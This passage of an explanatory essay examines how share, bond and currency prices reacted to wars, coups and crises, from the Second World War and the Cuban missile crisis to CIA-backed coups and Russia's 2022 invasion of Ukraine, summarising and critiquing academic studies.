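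During the First World War, American shares had done far better than British ones, and gold had kept its value. In October 1938 *The Economist* suggested that gold-mining shares and American industrial shares might offer better protection than British shares. But from September 1939 to May 1945 an index of British shares rose by 63%, while the Dow Jones index of American shares rose by 6% in pounds. Ferguson also found that, after inflation and with dividends reinvested, British shares stood on average 50% above their 1938 level between 1939 and 1948, and American shares 25% above it. Aluminium, which had tripled in price during the First World War, became cheaper during the Second.

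Ferguson blames the outdated lessons of 1914. In a comment printed with Ferguson's study, the economist Barry Eichengreen suggests instead that British investors had expected war for years, so share prices had already fallen and had no reason to fall again when it began. He adds that Americans underestimated the chance that they would have to fight until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

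If Eichengreen is right, the high wartime return on British shares is evidence that investors foresaw the war. There may also have been a peso problem. In 1940 investors in British shares had to allow for a German invasion that never came, so anyone who bought then would have done well simply because Britain survived.

Eichengreen suggests testing his idea by starting the comparison before the war. The result might not support it, because American shares had already lost almost half their value in the recession of 1937 and 1938. Other economists at the same meeting said that wartime share prices reveal little. Lawrence Summers noted that rationing can force people to invest money they would rather spend. Hélène Rey observed that share prices rose until 1945 even in Germany, where the exchange may have been cut off from the rest of the world. Lawrence Katz pointed to higher taxes on companies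 and wealthy investors, which might have lowered American share prices if investors had foreseen them in 1940.

### Memory of the last disaster

Ferguson explains the contrast between 1914 and 1939 by arguing that investors learn only from recent history. He suggests that a world war stops influencing them after about twenty-five years, because most of those who lived through it have retired. When he wrote in 2008, the heads of five large American banks had worked in finance for just over twenty-five years on average. The Second World War began only twenty-one years after the First ended, about half the gap between the previous major European war and 1914.

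Eichengreen connects this to disaster myopia, a theory that Jack Guttentag and Richard Herring applied to international banking in 1985. According to the theory, lenders underestimate the chance of a disaster, increasingly so as time passes since the last one. Competition spreads the mistake, because a cautious bank that charges extra for the risk loses customers to careless rivals and then lowers its charges too. Guttentag and Herring thought the problem was worse where information is scarce, where managers invest other people's money, and where lenders expect the government to rescue them.

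Investors' reaction to the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 fits the idea that they look to the most recent war as a guide. They bought shares in Rhodesian copper mines and other producers of raw materials because the Second World War had raised prices permanently. Most raw materials did become more expensive, with peak rises ranging from 14% for wheat to 79% for sugar, but gold became cheaper.

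Rey objects that Ferguson has only four episodes, all different, and that markets may have stayed calm in some periods because investors judged the danger to be small. Investors also did better before 1939 because Hitler rearmed and broke treaties in public for more than four years, whereas in July 1914 the danger grew mostly in private messages between governments. Investors in 1938 had both the memory of a great war and open signs of another, so their behaviour cannot show whether memory alone would have alerted them.

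## Share prices during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962

Holders of Belgian and German bonds could still collect after the Second World War because governments, banks and courts had survived it. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a war that might have destroyed those institutions and killed the bondholders.

On 16 October President John F. Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. His government kept this secret for almost a week. At 7 p.m. on Monday 22 October, after the stock market had closed, he went on television to announce the discovery and a naval blockade of weapons shipments to the island. He said that the United States would not shrink from the risk of nuclear war. The following Sunday, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

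### Prices day by day

Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, studied daily share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico, copying the Canadian and Mexican figures from old newspapers.

| October 1962 | The crisis | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 22 | Rumours of American action; Kennedy's speech in the evening | New York falls before the speech |
| Tuesday 23 | The United States sets out the blockade | S&P 500 −2.67%; Toronto −1.78%; Mexico City up |
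| Wednesday 24 | News of a letter in which Khrushchev says he will not act rashly | New York rebounds |
| Saturday 27 | Washington recalls about 14,000 air force reservists | No trading |
| Sunday 28 | Khrushchev announces the withdrawal | No trading |
| Monday 29 | First trading day after the announcement | A long rise begins in all three markets |

In his comment on Ferguson, Eichengreen writes that the Dow Jones index fell by 1.85% on 22 October, before Kennedy's speech, and by a further 2% the next day. The fall before the speech was probably smaller. Time magazine reported that the Dow lost 10.54 points on 23 October, its biggest drop in four months. With the index just below 570, that was a fall of 1.85%, so Eichengreen may have put the figure on the wrong day. Burdekin and Siklos list the S&P 500's worst days between 1960 and 1965, all with losses of at least 1.56%, and 22 October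 is not among them. On either set of figures, traders gave no useful warning, because on 21 October the press already had word of a possible blockade.

The S&P 500's loss on 23 October was its fourth worst in those six years. The index had lost 6.68% on 28 May 1962, for reasons that a journalist who covered that crash called "unfathomable". The Toronto market had eleven worse days than 23 October.

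War fears also lowered share prices in London, Frankfurt, Tokyo and Johannesburg, according to Time, while speculators bid up sugar, grain, copper, rubber and cotton. Gold reached its highest price of the year in London, but at $35.175 an ounce it was only half a percent above the official $35. Ferguson points out that central banks were by then pooling gold to control the price, so it could not reflect demand.

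The American exchanges were closed on Saturday 27 October, probably the most dangerous day of the crisis, so no share price shows how investors would have reacted to that day's news. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace that day, and a Soviet submarine captain who believed he was under attack ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo.

### What later studies found

Burdekin and Siklos used a statistical test to find when the behaviour of share returns changed. With American data for 1962 alone, the test found a change on 23 October. With data up to 1965, it found one in June 1962 and none in October. Of 38 American companies, 24 showed no change in those years, and only four showed one between 25 and 29 October. In a model that allows for calm and turbulent periods, American returns were about 0.4 percentage points a day below normal during the crisis.

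Burdekin and Siklos give more weight to the worst 1% of trading days. On those days, higher American market uncertainty, measured by how extreme recent price changes had been, was associated with returns more than one percentage point lower in all three countries. They conclude that the crisis made uncertainty more damaging. The evidence is thin, because the worst 1% of each sample of about 550 days is only five or six days. Mexican shares rose on 23 October, and none of the crisis days is among Mexico's twenty worst, so the Mexican result must come from other events.

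They also suggest that leaks about Soviet arms in Cuba may have contributed to the long fall in American shares earlier in 1962. This is unlikely, because the worst losses came in May and June, and the CIA did not warn until late August that missiles might be on their way.

*No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?* (Finer, 2021) compares 601 companies by the location of their head offices, because American officials and the public both expected Soviet bombs to fall first on the biggest cities. On 23 October, shares in companies based in the ten largest urban areas fell by 0.73 percentage points more than shares in companies based elsewhere. Among the larger half of companies, the gap was 0.99 points, and it closed as the crisis eased. When Finer assigned companies to the big cities at random a thousand times, he very rarely got a gap as large.

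A head office is only a rough guide to where a company would lose its factories, staff and customers, so the measured gap is probably too small. But Finer also found signs that big-city companies tended to do worse whenever the market fell, although 23 October still stood out. Shares in companies based in states with missile silos and bomber bases did not fall more than others, but there were only ten such companies.

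If investors expected a nuclear war to reduce the value of big-city companies by 50 percentage points more than that of other companies, the gap of 0.73 points implies that the speech raised the chance of such a war by about 1.5 percentage points. The true increase was probably larger, because the location of a company's head office is a poor measure of its exposure.

### Ignorance or low odds

Ferguson thinks prices moved so little partly because of ignorance. The public did not know that American nuclear bombers and missiles had gone to the highest level of alert short of general war, or that Kennedy was leaning towards an invasion. Neither the public nor Kennedy knew that the Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

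Eichengreen disputes this explanation. He remembers his parents waking him on what must have been 23 October, and he could tell from their faces that they understood how serious things were. The government also announced during the crisis that it was calling up reservists. Ferguson himself says that ignorance does not fully explain the calm. Investors lacked details that alarm historians today, but Kennedy had told them on television that there was a risk of nuclear war.

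Investors may have thought war unlikely. In City AM's *The S&P500 says the Cuban missile crisis never happened*, Lars Christensen of Danske Bank argues that shares would have dropped "like a stone" if the world had been on the brink. The S&P 500 was roughly flat over the thirteen days of the crisis. If investors expected war to halve share prices, the fall on 23 October implies that they raised their estimate of the probability of war by about five percentage points.

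Opinion polls suggest the public was more worried than that. In tense periods of the Cold War, almost half of Americans told Gallup that another world war was likely within five years. Finer used such polls, and the number of crises between 1953 and 1965, to estimate that people gave a typical crisis about a 9% chance of ending in nuclear war. He had to make strong assumptions, such as that a third of people saw no chance of nuclear war. He then built a model of share prices in which the world could be calm, tense or in crisis. The model matched the small fall of 23 October only if investors minded risk less than economists usually assume.

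Finer concludes that investors underreacted, that they were less averse to risk than economists think, or that the polls are a poor guide to what investors believed. His model also implies that share prices fall by about 4.6% when the world goes from calm to tense, and by 2.6% when tension becomes a crisis. If that is right, fear of nuclear war had already lowered share prices by most of its total effect before October 1962, and a study of the crisis week would not measure that earlier fall.

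### Why selling may be pointless

*The Economist* offered another explanation on 27 October, before the crisis was over. It wrote that businesses were bewildered "for the good reason that no considered view is possible". Some investors had followed the old rule of selling up and going home, but far more had "simply sat tight", which the magazine thought sensible. Ferguson agrees that hedging against a war fought with hydrogen bombs would have been futile.

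Suppose that in a week there will be either peace, with a share worth 100, or a war that kills everyone. A trader can keep the share or sell it for cash.

| Choice today | If peace holds | If everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the share | 100 | nothing |
| Sell for 100 | 100 | nothing |
| Sell for 95 | 95 | nothing |

A trader who sells a share for 95 when it would be worth 100 in peace loses 5 if peace holds and gains nothing if war comes. The trader should therefore refuse any price below 100, whether the chance of war is 1% or 90%. If everyone reasons this way, the share price does not move. Burdekin and Siklos point out that selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less does not help either, because the trader would have to survive to collect the profit.

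In an ordinary war, by contrast, the trader survives and cash keeps its value, so selling is profitable until the price has fallen by the probability of war times the loss it would cause.

In 1962 investors faced the risk of both annihilation and a smaller war. A trader who saw a 20% chance that everyone would die and a 5% chance of a smaller war that would halve the value of shares would consider only the outcomes in which they survived. The smaller war would make up 5 of the remaining 80 chances in 100, or about 6%, so the trader would value a share worth 100 in peacetime at about 97. A second trader who saw no chance of annihilation and a 6% chance of the smaller war would value it the same. The 2.67% fall on 23 October is consistent with either trader's beliefs, so Christensen can't infer from it that the danger of annihilation was small.

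However, not all investors thought that nuclear war would kill everyone. In a 1963 survey that Finer cites, most Americans believed the country could recover from one, although in a Gallup poll that year most put their own chance of surviving at no better than even. The lower prices of big-city companies and the demand for gold, which is useful only to someone who expects to find a buyer after the war, show that at least some investors were weighing survivable outcomes. Their selling is evidence about those outcomes, but not about how likely they thought annihilation was.

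A trader who expects other people to panic can also profit by selling, then buying back at a lower price once the crisis eases. Professional fund managers had less reason to sell. Finer notes that a manager who protected clients' money against nuclear war would gain little if war came, and only by surviving it. If war did not come, the manager would have to explain the lower returns.

### Spending instead of saving

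Rey raised a different objection to Ferguson. In most economic models, she said, people who believe the world might end spend their savings. In the example above, a trader who sells for 95 and spends the money before the war gains from the sale. If many people did this, shares and bonds would fall together and interest rates would rise.

Interest rates did not jump during the missile crisis in October 1962. The yield on four-week US government debt changed by about 0.005 percentage points on 23 October. But people have little time to spend their life savings in a week, and fear that lasts for years should affect saving more.

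Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, looked for this effect in the American economy after the Second World War. He added measures of how threatened people felt to a standard equation that predicts how much a country saves. One measure was based on the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it thinks the world is to nuclear war. He expected a greater threat to make people plan less far ahead, and so to reduce saving and investment.

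A 2% chance each year of being killed in a war should discourage saving about as much as a cut of two percentage points in the interest rate. Someone who saves $100 for twenty years at 5% interest will have $265. With that risk, the chance of living to spend it is about two in three, so the saver gets to spend $177 on average. An interest rate of 2.9% without the risk would give the same result. Because such a risk discourages saving, some economists look for fear of extinction in interest rates rather than share prices.

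The Doomsday Clock is a weak measure of public fear. The *Bulletin*'s staff set it, and they used only twelve settings between 1947 and 1984. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight from 1960 until 1963, even during the missile crisis. With so few changes, the effect of anything else that altered saving over those decades, such as taxes or pensions, could be mistaken for an effect of fear.

Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, avoided this problem by comparing individuals, using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who reported more fear of nuclear war were more likely to be running down their savings instead of adding to them, and they planned to save less. The link remained after they allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. Russett and Slemrod describe it as broadly consistent with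 other evidence across countries and over time.

Their surveys found that people who worried more about war saved less, but this doesn't prove that the fear caused the lower saving. People who are generally gloomy, or short of money, might both save less and worry more about war, and survey questions measure such traits imperfectly. The surveys also took place as the Cold War was ending, when probably few people thought nuclear war was as close as it had seemed in October 1962.

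## Shares in seized companies: Guatemala, Iran, Cuba and Chile, 1951 to 1973

In April 1961, Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs and failed to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose government had seized all American property on the island the year before. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) used share prices to study this and three other American-backed coup attempts. In each country, the government had seized property from companies whose shares traded in New York or London. A successful coup might bring the property back, so anyone who knew of the plans had a reason to buy the shares.

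| Country | Property seized | Main companies | Secret decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Oil fields and refinery, 1951 | Anglo-Iranian Oil | 3, June to July 1953 | Government falls, August 1953 |
| Guatemala | Farmland, 1953–54 | United Fruit | 4, August 1952 to April 1954 | Government falls, June 1954 |
| Cuba | All American property, 1960 | American Sugar, ITT, United Fruit | 3, March 1960 to January 1961 | Invasion fails, April 1961 |
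| Chile | Copper mines and other firms, from 1971 | Anaconda, Kennecott, ITT | 4, September 1970 to August 1973 | Government falls, September 1973 |

### Dating a secret decision

Dube, Kaplan and Naidu chose these four cases from a published list of 22 covert CIA operations, according to an early draft of their paper (2009). These were the only ones that aimed at a coup, had a planning record that is now public, and targeted a government that had seized property from a company listed on a stock exchange.

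The dates come from files the US government later released. For Iran, Dube and colleagues used a *New York Times* timeline based on the CIA's internal history. The timelines for Guatemala and Chile were compiled by a CIA historian and a 1975 Senate inquiry, respectively. Some of the records are precise to the minute. At 3:25 p.m. on 15 September 1970, President Richard Nixon began the meeting at which he ordered the CIA to act against Salvador Allende, the socialist who had just won Chile's presidential election. The CIA director's notes from the meeting became public in 1975 (Portside, 2020).

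Dube and colleagues counted a decision when a head of government or of an intelligence agency approved a coup, or when officials set aside at least $1 million for one. This gave them 14 decisions, including one cancellation, when the CIA halted its first plan for Guatemala in October 1952 after signs that it had leaked. The companies' shares should rise on good news for a coup and fall on a cancellation.

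They then predicted each share's return from how it usually moved with the market, and treated the remainder as the effect of the decision. They added up these remainders over four days or more, because secret information should take longer than public news to affect the price. They also gave more weight to companies with more at stake. Anaconda's claims in Chile came to 67% of what the company had been worth, and Anglo-Iranian's in Iran to 31%. The figure was about 15% for United Fruit in Guatemala and close to zero for General Motors in Chile.

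### Before the coup and after it

In the published study, a secret decision in favour of a coup raised the shares of a fully nationalised company by 9% over four days and by more than 13% over sixteen. Hardly any company had been fully nationalised, so the actual rises were smaller. In the draft, the average four-day rise was about 2.4% for both Anglo-Iranian and United Fruit.

The secret decisions moved prices more than the coups did. The draft estimates that the decisions together raised Anglo-Iranian's shares by 13.4%, and that the first trading day under the new government added 2.1%. For United Fruit the figures were 7.0% and 3.7%. An event study of the coups alone would therefore have missed most of the gain to shareholders, as with the invasion of Iraq.

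The rise in the share price after each decision can be used to estimate how much the decision changed the odds that traders gave to a coup. Suppose a United Fruit share was worth 100 before the seizures and 85 after them, when investors had given up on the Guatemalan property. A successful coup would then add 15. The draft's figures imply a rise of about 3.4% for each decision, which is 2.9 on a share worth 85. That is about a fifth of 15, so traders' estimate of the chance of recovering the property would have risen by about 20 percentage points. The same calculation gives about 10 points for Anglo-Iranian.

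The draft's own model gives smaller shifts of 12 points for Guatemala, 7 for Iran and 3 for Chile. All these figures are rough because they depend on estimates of what the property was worth. They also assume that companies would recover all their property after a coup, but Anglo-Iranian got only 40% of Iran's oil assets after the coup there. If traders expected such a partial recovery, their odds of a coup must have risen by more than these figures.

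### Leak or coincidence

Share prices could rise after a secret decision even if the secret did not leak. The decision might have coincided with public news, or officials might have acted because relations with the country were visibly getting worse. Dube and colleagues tested several such explanations.

The result hardly changed when Dube and colleagues allowed for how often the *New York Times* mentioned the country and for public events such as seizures and elections. Other companies in the same industries did not rise. The shares showed no trend in the month before a decision, which suggests that the CIA was not responding to a slump in their value. The rise disappeared when Dube and colleagues moved all the dates forwards or backwards by 5 to 40 trading days or by a year.

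The study also compared each of the 14 four-day returns with the usual range of returns for the same companies. By chance, one or two should have been in the top tenth, but six were. About half of the decisions had no clear effect. We would expect this mix if some decisions leaked and others stayed secret.

The main weakness of the evidence for leaks is that it rests mainly on seven decisions about two companies. *Institution shocks and economic outcomes* (Girardi and Bowles, 2018) points out that the effect of the secret decisions on Chile was small and statistically insignificant, and the draft found no effect for Cuba. The newspaper test was also of little use for Iran, because the *New York Times* mentioned the country on all but 15 days in more than two years.

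Leaks are plausible, however, because the coup planners and the company owners knew one another. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA during the Guatemalan coup, had sat on United Fruit's board. His brother John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had worked for the company as a lawyer, and another senior diplomat was the brother of its former president. The company had lobbied hard for action against the Guatemalan government. These ties don't show who bought the shares, and Dube and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the trading began with officials or with businessmen.

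Widespread leaks probably explain the absence of an effect in Cuba. The press reported so much of the plan beforehand that President Kennedy complained that Castro needed no spies in the United States because he could read the newspapers. By the time of the landing, share prices already reflected the hope of recovering the property. Cuban American Sugar rose by about a fifth to 23¾, its highest price of the year, as the invasion began, then closed the week at 19¾. On the last day of the invasion, shares in the companies with property in Cuba fell by 3.7% on average.

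Share prices can move on secret plans if a few people know of them and can profit. But these prices would have been of little use as a warning to the governments concerned. Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, was overthrown two months after the first joint approval of the plan. If he had watched Anglo-Iranian's shares in that time, he would have seen several rises of two or three per cent, which could have come from any rumour about a settlement. The pattern became visible only when historians could match the prices to the dates of the planning.

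### The Santiago exchange before the vote of 1970

Investors in Chile could tell from public information when their property might be in danger. Before the presidential election of 4 September 1970, Allende's coalition, Unidad Popular, promised to nationalise every activity with a strong influence on the country's development. Allende won 36.6% of the vote, ahead of Jorge Alessandri, a right-wing former president, with 35.3%, and the Christian Democrat Radomiro Tomic, with 28.1%.

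Girardi and Bowles bought the daily values of the Santiago share index from the exchange and copied the prices of individual shares from the newspaper *El Mercurio*. The exchange stayed shut on the Monday after the vote, officially for technical reasons. On Tuesday 8 September the index fell by 22%, its largest one-day fall between 1961 and 2016. By the end of the month it had lost 48.6%.

The 22% understates the first day's losses because shares in only 32 of 167 companies traded. Sellers could not find buyers for the rest. The shares that traded fell by 41% on average, and most of the others fell by a similar percentage when they traded later in the month.

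To estimate how much of this loss investors had expected, Girardi and Bowles used surveys by the pollster Eduardo Hamuy, who asked people in the capital whom they expected to win. In the last two months before the vote, about 30% of those with an opinion named Allende. Girardi and Bowles estimated the figure at 13.7% for people with an expensive home and enough income to save, who were more likely to own shares. They treated that as the chance investors gave Allende, and concluded that his victory cost shareholders about 56% of the share price on the eve of the vote, including the part of the loss investors had already expected.

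On these numbers, share prices before the election were only about 7% below where they would have been if investors had ruled Allende out. If investors had given each of the three candidates an equal chance, prices would have been about 20% below that level.

The 13.7% is probably too low. It is the share of people who thought Allende the most likely winner, not the chance they gave him. If every shareholder had given Alessandri a 70% chance and Allende 30%, none of them would have named Allende. Girardi and Bowles call their assumption crude, but they had no better data. The true discount before the vote was therefore perhaps between 7% and 20%.

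Either way, most of the loss came as a surprise, which the polls help to explain. In August, surveys published in *El Mercurio* put Alessandri about 11 points ahead of Allende in greater Santiago. Hamuy's surveys of the city in July and August put Alessandri's lead at only two to six points. Investors who relied on the newspaper had reason to feel safe. Wealthy people were also more confident than everybody else in the same surveys, perhaps because they mixed mostly with people who were not going to vote for Allende.

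Companies on the exchange also paid record dividends in August, September and October 1970, which may have been another sign of alarm. Girardi and Bowles read this as shareholders taking their wealth out of Chilean companies, since dividends let them do so without having to find a buyer for their shares. The withdrawals seem to have started before the vote. Share prices had also been falling since 1964 under Eduardo Frei, a Christian Democrat who carried out land reform and began to take over the copper mines. Some of that decline may have reflected fear of worse to come, but nobody can separate it from the effect of Frei's own policies.

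The threat to property seems to have lowered share prices, rather than fear of higher wages or a badly run economy. If shareholders had feared those instead, companies with large wage bills, or companies whose profits depended most on growth, should have lost more than others, but they did not. Prices fell by much the same amount in banking, textiles, farming and commerce. Shareholders had good reason to fear for companies in all these sectors, since by September 1973 nationalised firms produced 39% of Chile's output outside farming.

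### The coup of 1973

On 11 September 1973 the army under General Augusto Pinochet overthrew Allende. The Santiago exchange had closed four trading days before the coup and stayed shut for three trading days after it. When it reopened on 17 September the index rose by almost 80%, or about 67% after inflation. Girardi and Bowles wondered whether somebody had closed the exchange because the coup was coming, but found no direct evidence of this.

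The index had also risen clearly in the 25 trading days before the coup. Some investors probably expected one, because an attempt had failed earlier that year. But consumer prices in mid-1973 were rising at almost 1,600% a year, or about 27% a month, so shares had to rise by roughly a third over those five weeks just to keep their value. The climb is therefore weak evidence of foresight unless it was much steeper than that.

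The size of the jump shows that investors had been far from certain. They may have thought a coup likely but doubted that it would succeed or that the generals would hand companies back. Girardi and Bowles had no surveys for 1973 like those of 1970, so they could not work out the odds.

The coup moved share prices much less in New York than in Santiago. Anaconda, the copper company with the most to regain in Chile, rose by 4% on the day. The state had held its mines for two years, and its shareholders seem to have expected to get little back. Most companies on the Santiago exchange still belonged to their shareholders, and the coup removed the threat of seizure.

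The rise in Santiago share prices reflected investors' expectations about who would own Chilean companies, and it was a poor forecast of the country's economy. *The Influence of Pinochet on the Chilean Miracle* (Escalante, 2022) compares Chile with a weighted average of similar countries and finds that Chile's income per head was well below that average for at least fifteen years after the coup.

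### Lisbon before April 1974

On 25 April 1974, seven months after Pinochet's coup, officers in Portugal overthrew a dictatorship that dated from 1926. The revolution moved to the left, and during 1975 the state took over almost all banks and insurance companies and much of heavy industry. By 1978 state-owned companies produced an estimated 24% of national output.

The Portuguese Business Cycle Dating Committee's *Recession of 1973-78* (2023) reports that share prices and trading on the Lisbon exchange fell sharply from November 1973, about five months before the army's coup in April 1974. This is weak evidence that investors foresaw the coup, because the fall had two obvious causes unrelated to the army. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut off supplies to Portugal, which had let American planes use an air base in the Azores during the Yom Kippur War, and oil provided three quarters of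 the country's energy. On 1 December the authorities raised a key lending rate from 6.75% to 9.25%, partly to cool a boom in the stock market.

Oil and interest rates seem enough to explain the fall, and the boom before it suggests that investors did not fear a revolution. By 1973 Portugal had been fighting wars in its African colonies for more than a decade. The army's weariness with those wars was one of the main causes of the coup, but investors were still bidding up share prices that year.

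Investors who feared for the empire had reason to sell shares in the companies that operated there. These companies lost even more than those at home, because the colonies became independent in 1975 and the new governments nationalised some businesses while others collapsed. None was left on the exchange when share trading resumed in 1977. *The Lisbon Stock Exchange in the Twentieth Century* (Mata, Costa and Justino, 2017) builds one index for the whole exchange and another for the overseas companies, so one could test for this fear by checking whether the second fell earlier or further than the first in the winter of 1973.

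For decades after the Great Depression, however, the overseas companies earned higher returns than the rest of the market, with larger swings in price. Part of that extra return may have compensated investors for the risk that Portugal would lose its colonies. If so, this was a peso problem in which investors collected the premium for forty years before the feared event happened. The extra return may also have compensated them for holding shares that were hard to sell.

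Shareholders in Lisbon could not react once the revolution had begun. The new authorities suspended the stock exchange, limited cash withdrawals and, in May 1975, ended the free conversion of escudos into foreign currency. By the time shares traded again, the state owned many of the companies.

### A date, a target and a place to sell

The shares of United Fruit and Anglo-Iranian moved early because some people knew about the coups and roughly when they would happen, a combination that is seldom found. Someone who buys with borrowed money pays interest while waiting, so a tip that a government will fall by the summer is worth much more than a belief that it will fall eventually. In Chile, where American plotting dragged on for three years, the secret decisions had little effect on share prices.

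They could also bet on a single company. A coup in Guatemala was worth about 15% of the value of United Fruit but next to nothing to the New York market as a whole, so a buyer of United Fruit didn't need a view on anything else. A 2% move in one company's shares stands out against the rest of the market. Investors in Santiago and Lisbon faced a threat to every company on the exchange, so a fall could always have come from oil, interest rates or business conditions instead.

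Most importantly, the coups took place far from where the shares traded. The New York and London exchanges stayed open whoever won in Guatemala City or Tehran, so an insider could buy shares before a coup and collect the profit afterward. No new government in Guatemala or Iran could cancel the trade or seize the profit. In Santiago, the exchange closed both before and after the coup, and most shares had no buyers on the day owners needed to sell. Owners whose only market is inside the country can be trapped, as foreign holders of Russian shares were in 2022.

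The same conditions make some secrets more likely than others to reach prices. Every insider in the American cases stood to gain by buying quietly, whether or not it was legal, in a market that would keep operating. Someone who knew that a government was about to seize companies would have to sell instead, and would then need somewhere safe to put the money. Chilean shareholders who took their dividends in August 1970 had some cash out of their companies, but they still had to get it out of Chile.

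## Russian assets before the invasion of Ukraine, and markets before the 2026 war with Iran

Investors could judge the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from public information, whereas the buyers of United Fruit shares had depended on leaks. In late October 2021, news services began publishing intelligence reports of unusual Russian troop movements. Anyone could look at satellite pictures of the build-up, and in January the American government said it feared that Russia was preparing a pretext to invade. Russian shares and bonds also traded in large amounts every day, and foreigners did about half of the share trading in Moscow.

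### Four months of warnings

Prices of Russian assets began to fall when the reports began. The rouble lost about 8% against the dollar in the four weeks from late October, according to Reuters. By mid-January the RTS, an index of Russian shares priced in dollars, had fallen by about a quarter from its October record. Falling oil prices usually explain a weak rouble, but BOFIT's *Russian markets fall as geopolitical tensions rise* (2022), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland, notes that the rouble slipped in the new year even though the price of Russian oil rose by nearly 20%.

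Ukrainian government bonds had barely reacted to earlier Russian troop build-ups, but in November 2021 a bond due in 2024 fell from about 107 to 100 in two weeks, according to Wirz (2021), *Government-debt markets shrugged off earlier Russian troop buildups*. On 17 January 2022 some Ukrainian bonds were close to 80, down from 100 little more than a month earlier. Five-year default insurance that day cost 9.18% a year for Ukraine and 2.15% for Russia, according to Jones and Strohecker (2022), *Ukraine bonds sink into distress, Russia drops as tensions mount*. If investors expected to lose three quarters of their money in a default, those prices imply a yearly default risk of about 12% for Ukraine and 3% for Russia.

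Russian government bonds are harder to interpret. The yield on ten-year rouble bonds rose from 7.5% to 9.75% in the three months to late January, but the central bank was also raising interest rates to fight inflation. Sales by foreigners are a clearer sign of fear. The Bank of Russia calculated that foreigners sold a net 107.5 billion roubles of shares between 13 and 25 January, while the market fell by 14.9%.

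Then prices recovered. Hirtenstein (2022), in *Investors Bet Ukraine-Russia War Will Be Averted*, reported on 11 February that the rouble had gained 3% since the start of the month and that the cost of insuring Ukrainian debt had more than halved from its January peak. Hedge funds' bets on a stronger rouble were the largest in 23 months. Over roughly the same period, Russia had increased its battalion groups near the border from 60 to 83, according to American officials.

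Some investors thought an invasion unlikely. Uday Patnaik of Legal & General, who had just bought more Russian bonds, said, "I just don't think Putin would do this without an element of surprise." Others pointed to Russia's $630 billion of reserves. Timothy Ash of BlueBay called the optimism naive, but his firm owned some Russian assets because clients measured its performance against an index that included them. Fund managers had a similar reason not to sell during the Cuban missile crisis.

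The recovery is also consistent with Tong (2022), *The Repercussions of War Risks*, which studied share prices, currencies and bonds in up to 87 countries from January 2021 to the first days of the war. The effect of any single piece of war news peaked within about 15 days and disappeared within a month. Investors in Brussels before 1914 also saw shares recover after each war scare.

### The forecasters' odds

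Prices can be compared with published odds, as Leigh and colleagues did for Iraq. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus estimate the probability of future events, usually without staking money. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) lists their combined odds that Russia would invade during 2022.

| Date | Odds of invasion | Prices at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | 35% | Ukrainian bonds near 100 |
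| 18 January 2022 | 52% | Some Ukrainian bonds near 80; Russian shares falling |
| 12 February | 65% | Rouble and both countries' bonds recovering |
| 19 February | 75% | Rouble about 9% cheaper because of the crisis, by Goldman Sachs's estimate |
| 22 February | 89% | Russian shares rebound after their worst day of the crisis so far |

The forecasters also became calmer in late January. On the 31st they put the odds of an invasion at 44%, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that follows prediction markets. But they raised the odds sharply over the next fortnight, while investors were still buying roubles.

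Metaculus did better than most of its rivals, so quoting it alone makes forecasters look better than they were. Manifold, where people bet with play money, stood at 36% on 14 February and barely reached 50% before the invasion. Insight Prediction, which used real money, was at 78% on the eve of the war. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) quotes Insight Prediction's founder as saying that a single trader had bought most, and perhaps all, of the bets against an invasion. The question also covered smaller invasions than the one that took place, so a forecaster could give 89% to an invasion and still expect Russia to stop in the eastern provinces that separatists already partly held.

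### When war risk entered share prices

In *Expect the unexpected* (2022), later published in *Finance Research Letters*, Granat, Nagy and colleagues tried to find the day when share prices began to reflect the danger. Their study builds on a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985, according to the Economania blog's *The Russo-Ukrainian Crisis*.

In Kyle's model, one trader knows what an asset will soon be worth. The other traders don't, and they buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A dealer sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders. If the informed trader sold everything at once, the dealer would infer that the asset was overpriced and cut the price, so the trader sells a little at a time, and the other traders' orders disguise the sales. The price therefore moves gradually towards the asset's true value and gets there about when the news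 becomes public.

Granat and colleagues applied this to share indices in 63 countries, after removing the movements that world markets could explain. They took each index's level on 24 February as its true value in the event of war, then checked whether the indices with furthest still to fall were already falling fastest. The indices closed about 0.9% of the remaining gap to that level each day in early October, 2.8% in the first half of January and 9.1% in the last eight trading days before the invasion. Using a second calculation, they dated the start of this process to 6 January, 49 days before the war, with a margin of error of a few days.

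The method has a serious weakness, because it uses the final price to explain the earlier ones. If an index moves at random and ends 10 points lower after a hundred days, it loses an average of a tenth of a point a day, which is 1% of the initial gap to the final price. With ten days left, the average daily loss is a tenth of the remaining gap. The share of the gap that closes each day therefore rises toward the end even if nobody foresees anything. Random movement would give about 1% a day in early October and 3% in the first half of January, almost exactly what the study found. It would give 11% or more in the last days, or somewhat less if the final day brought an unusually large fall.

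The rising trend is therefore not evidence of informed trading, and the date of 6 January is doubtful. Running the same test on months without a war would show how much of the result the test produces automatically. The bond and currency prices are better evidence and suggest that investors began to react in November.

### The day of the invasion

On 21 February President Vladimir Putin recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent. The MOEX, the main index of Russian shares priced in roubles, fell by 10.5% and the RTS by 13.2% (Marrow, 2022). The RTS dropped another 10% the next morning but was up 2.1% on the day by the evening, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Markets Pare Losses Following Plunge on Recognition of Ukraine Separatists* (2022). Some investors apparently thought that Putin would go no further than recognising the regions.

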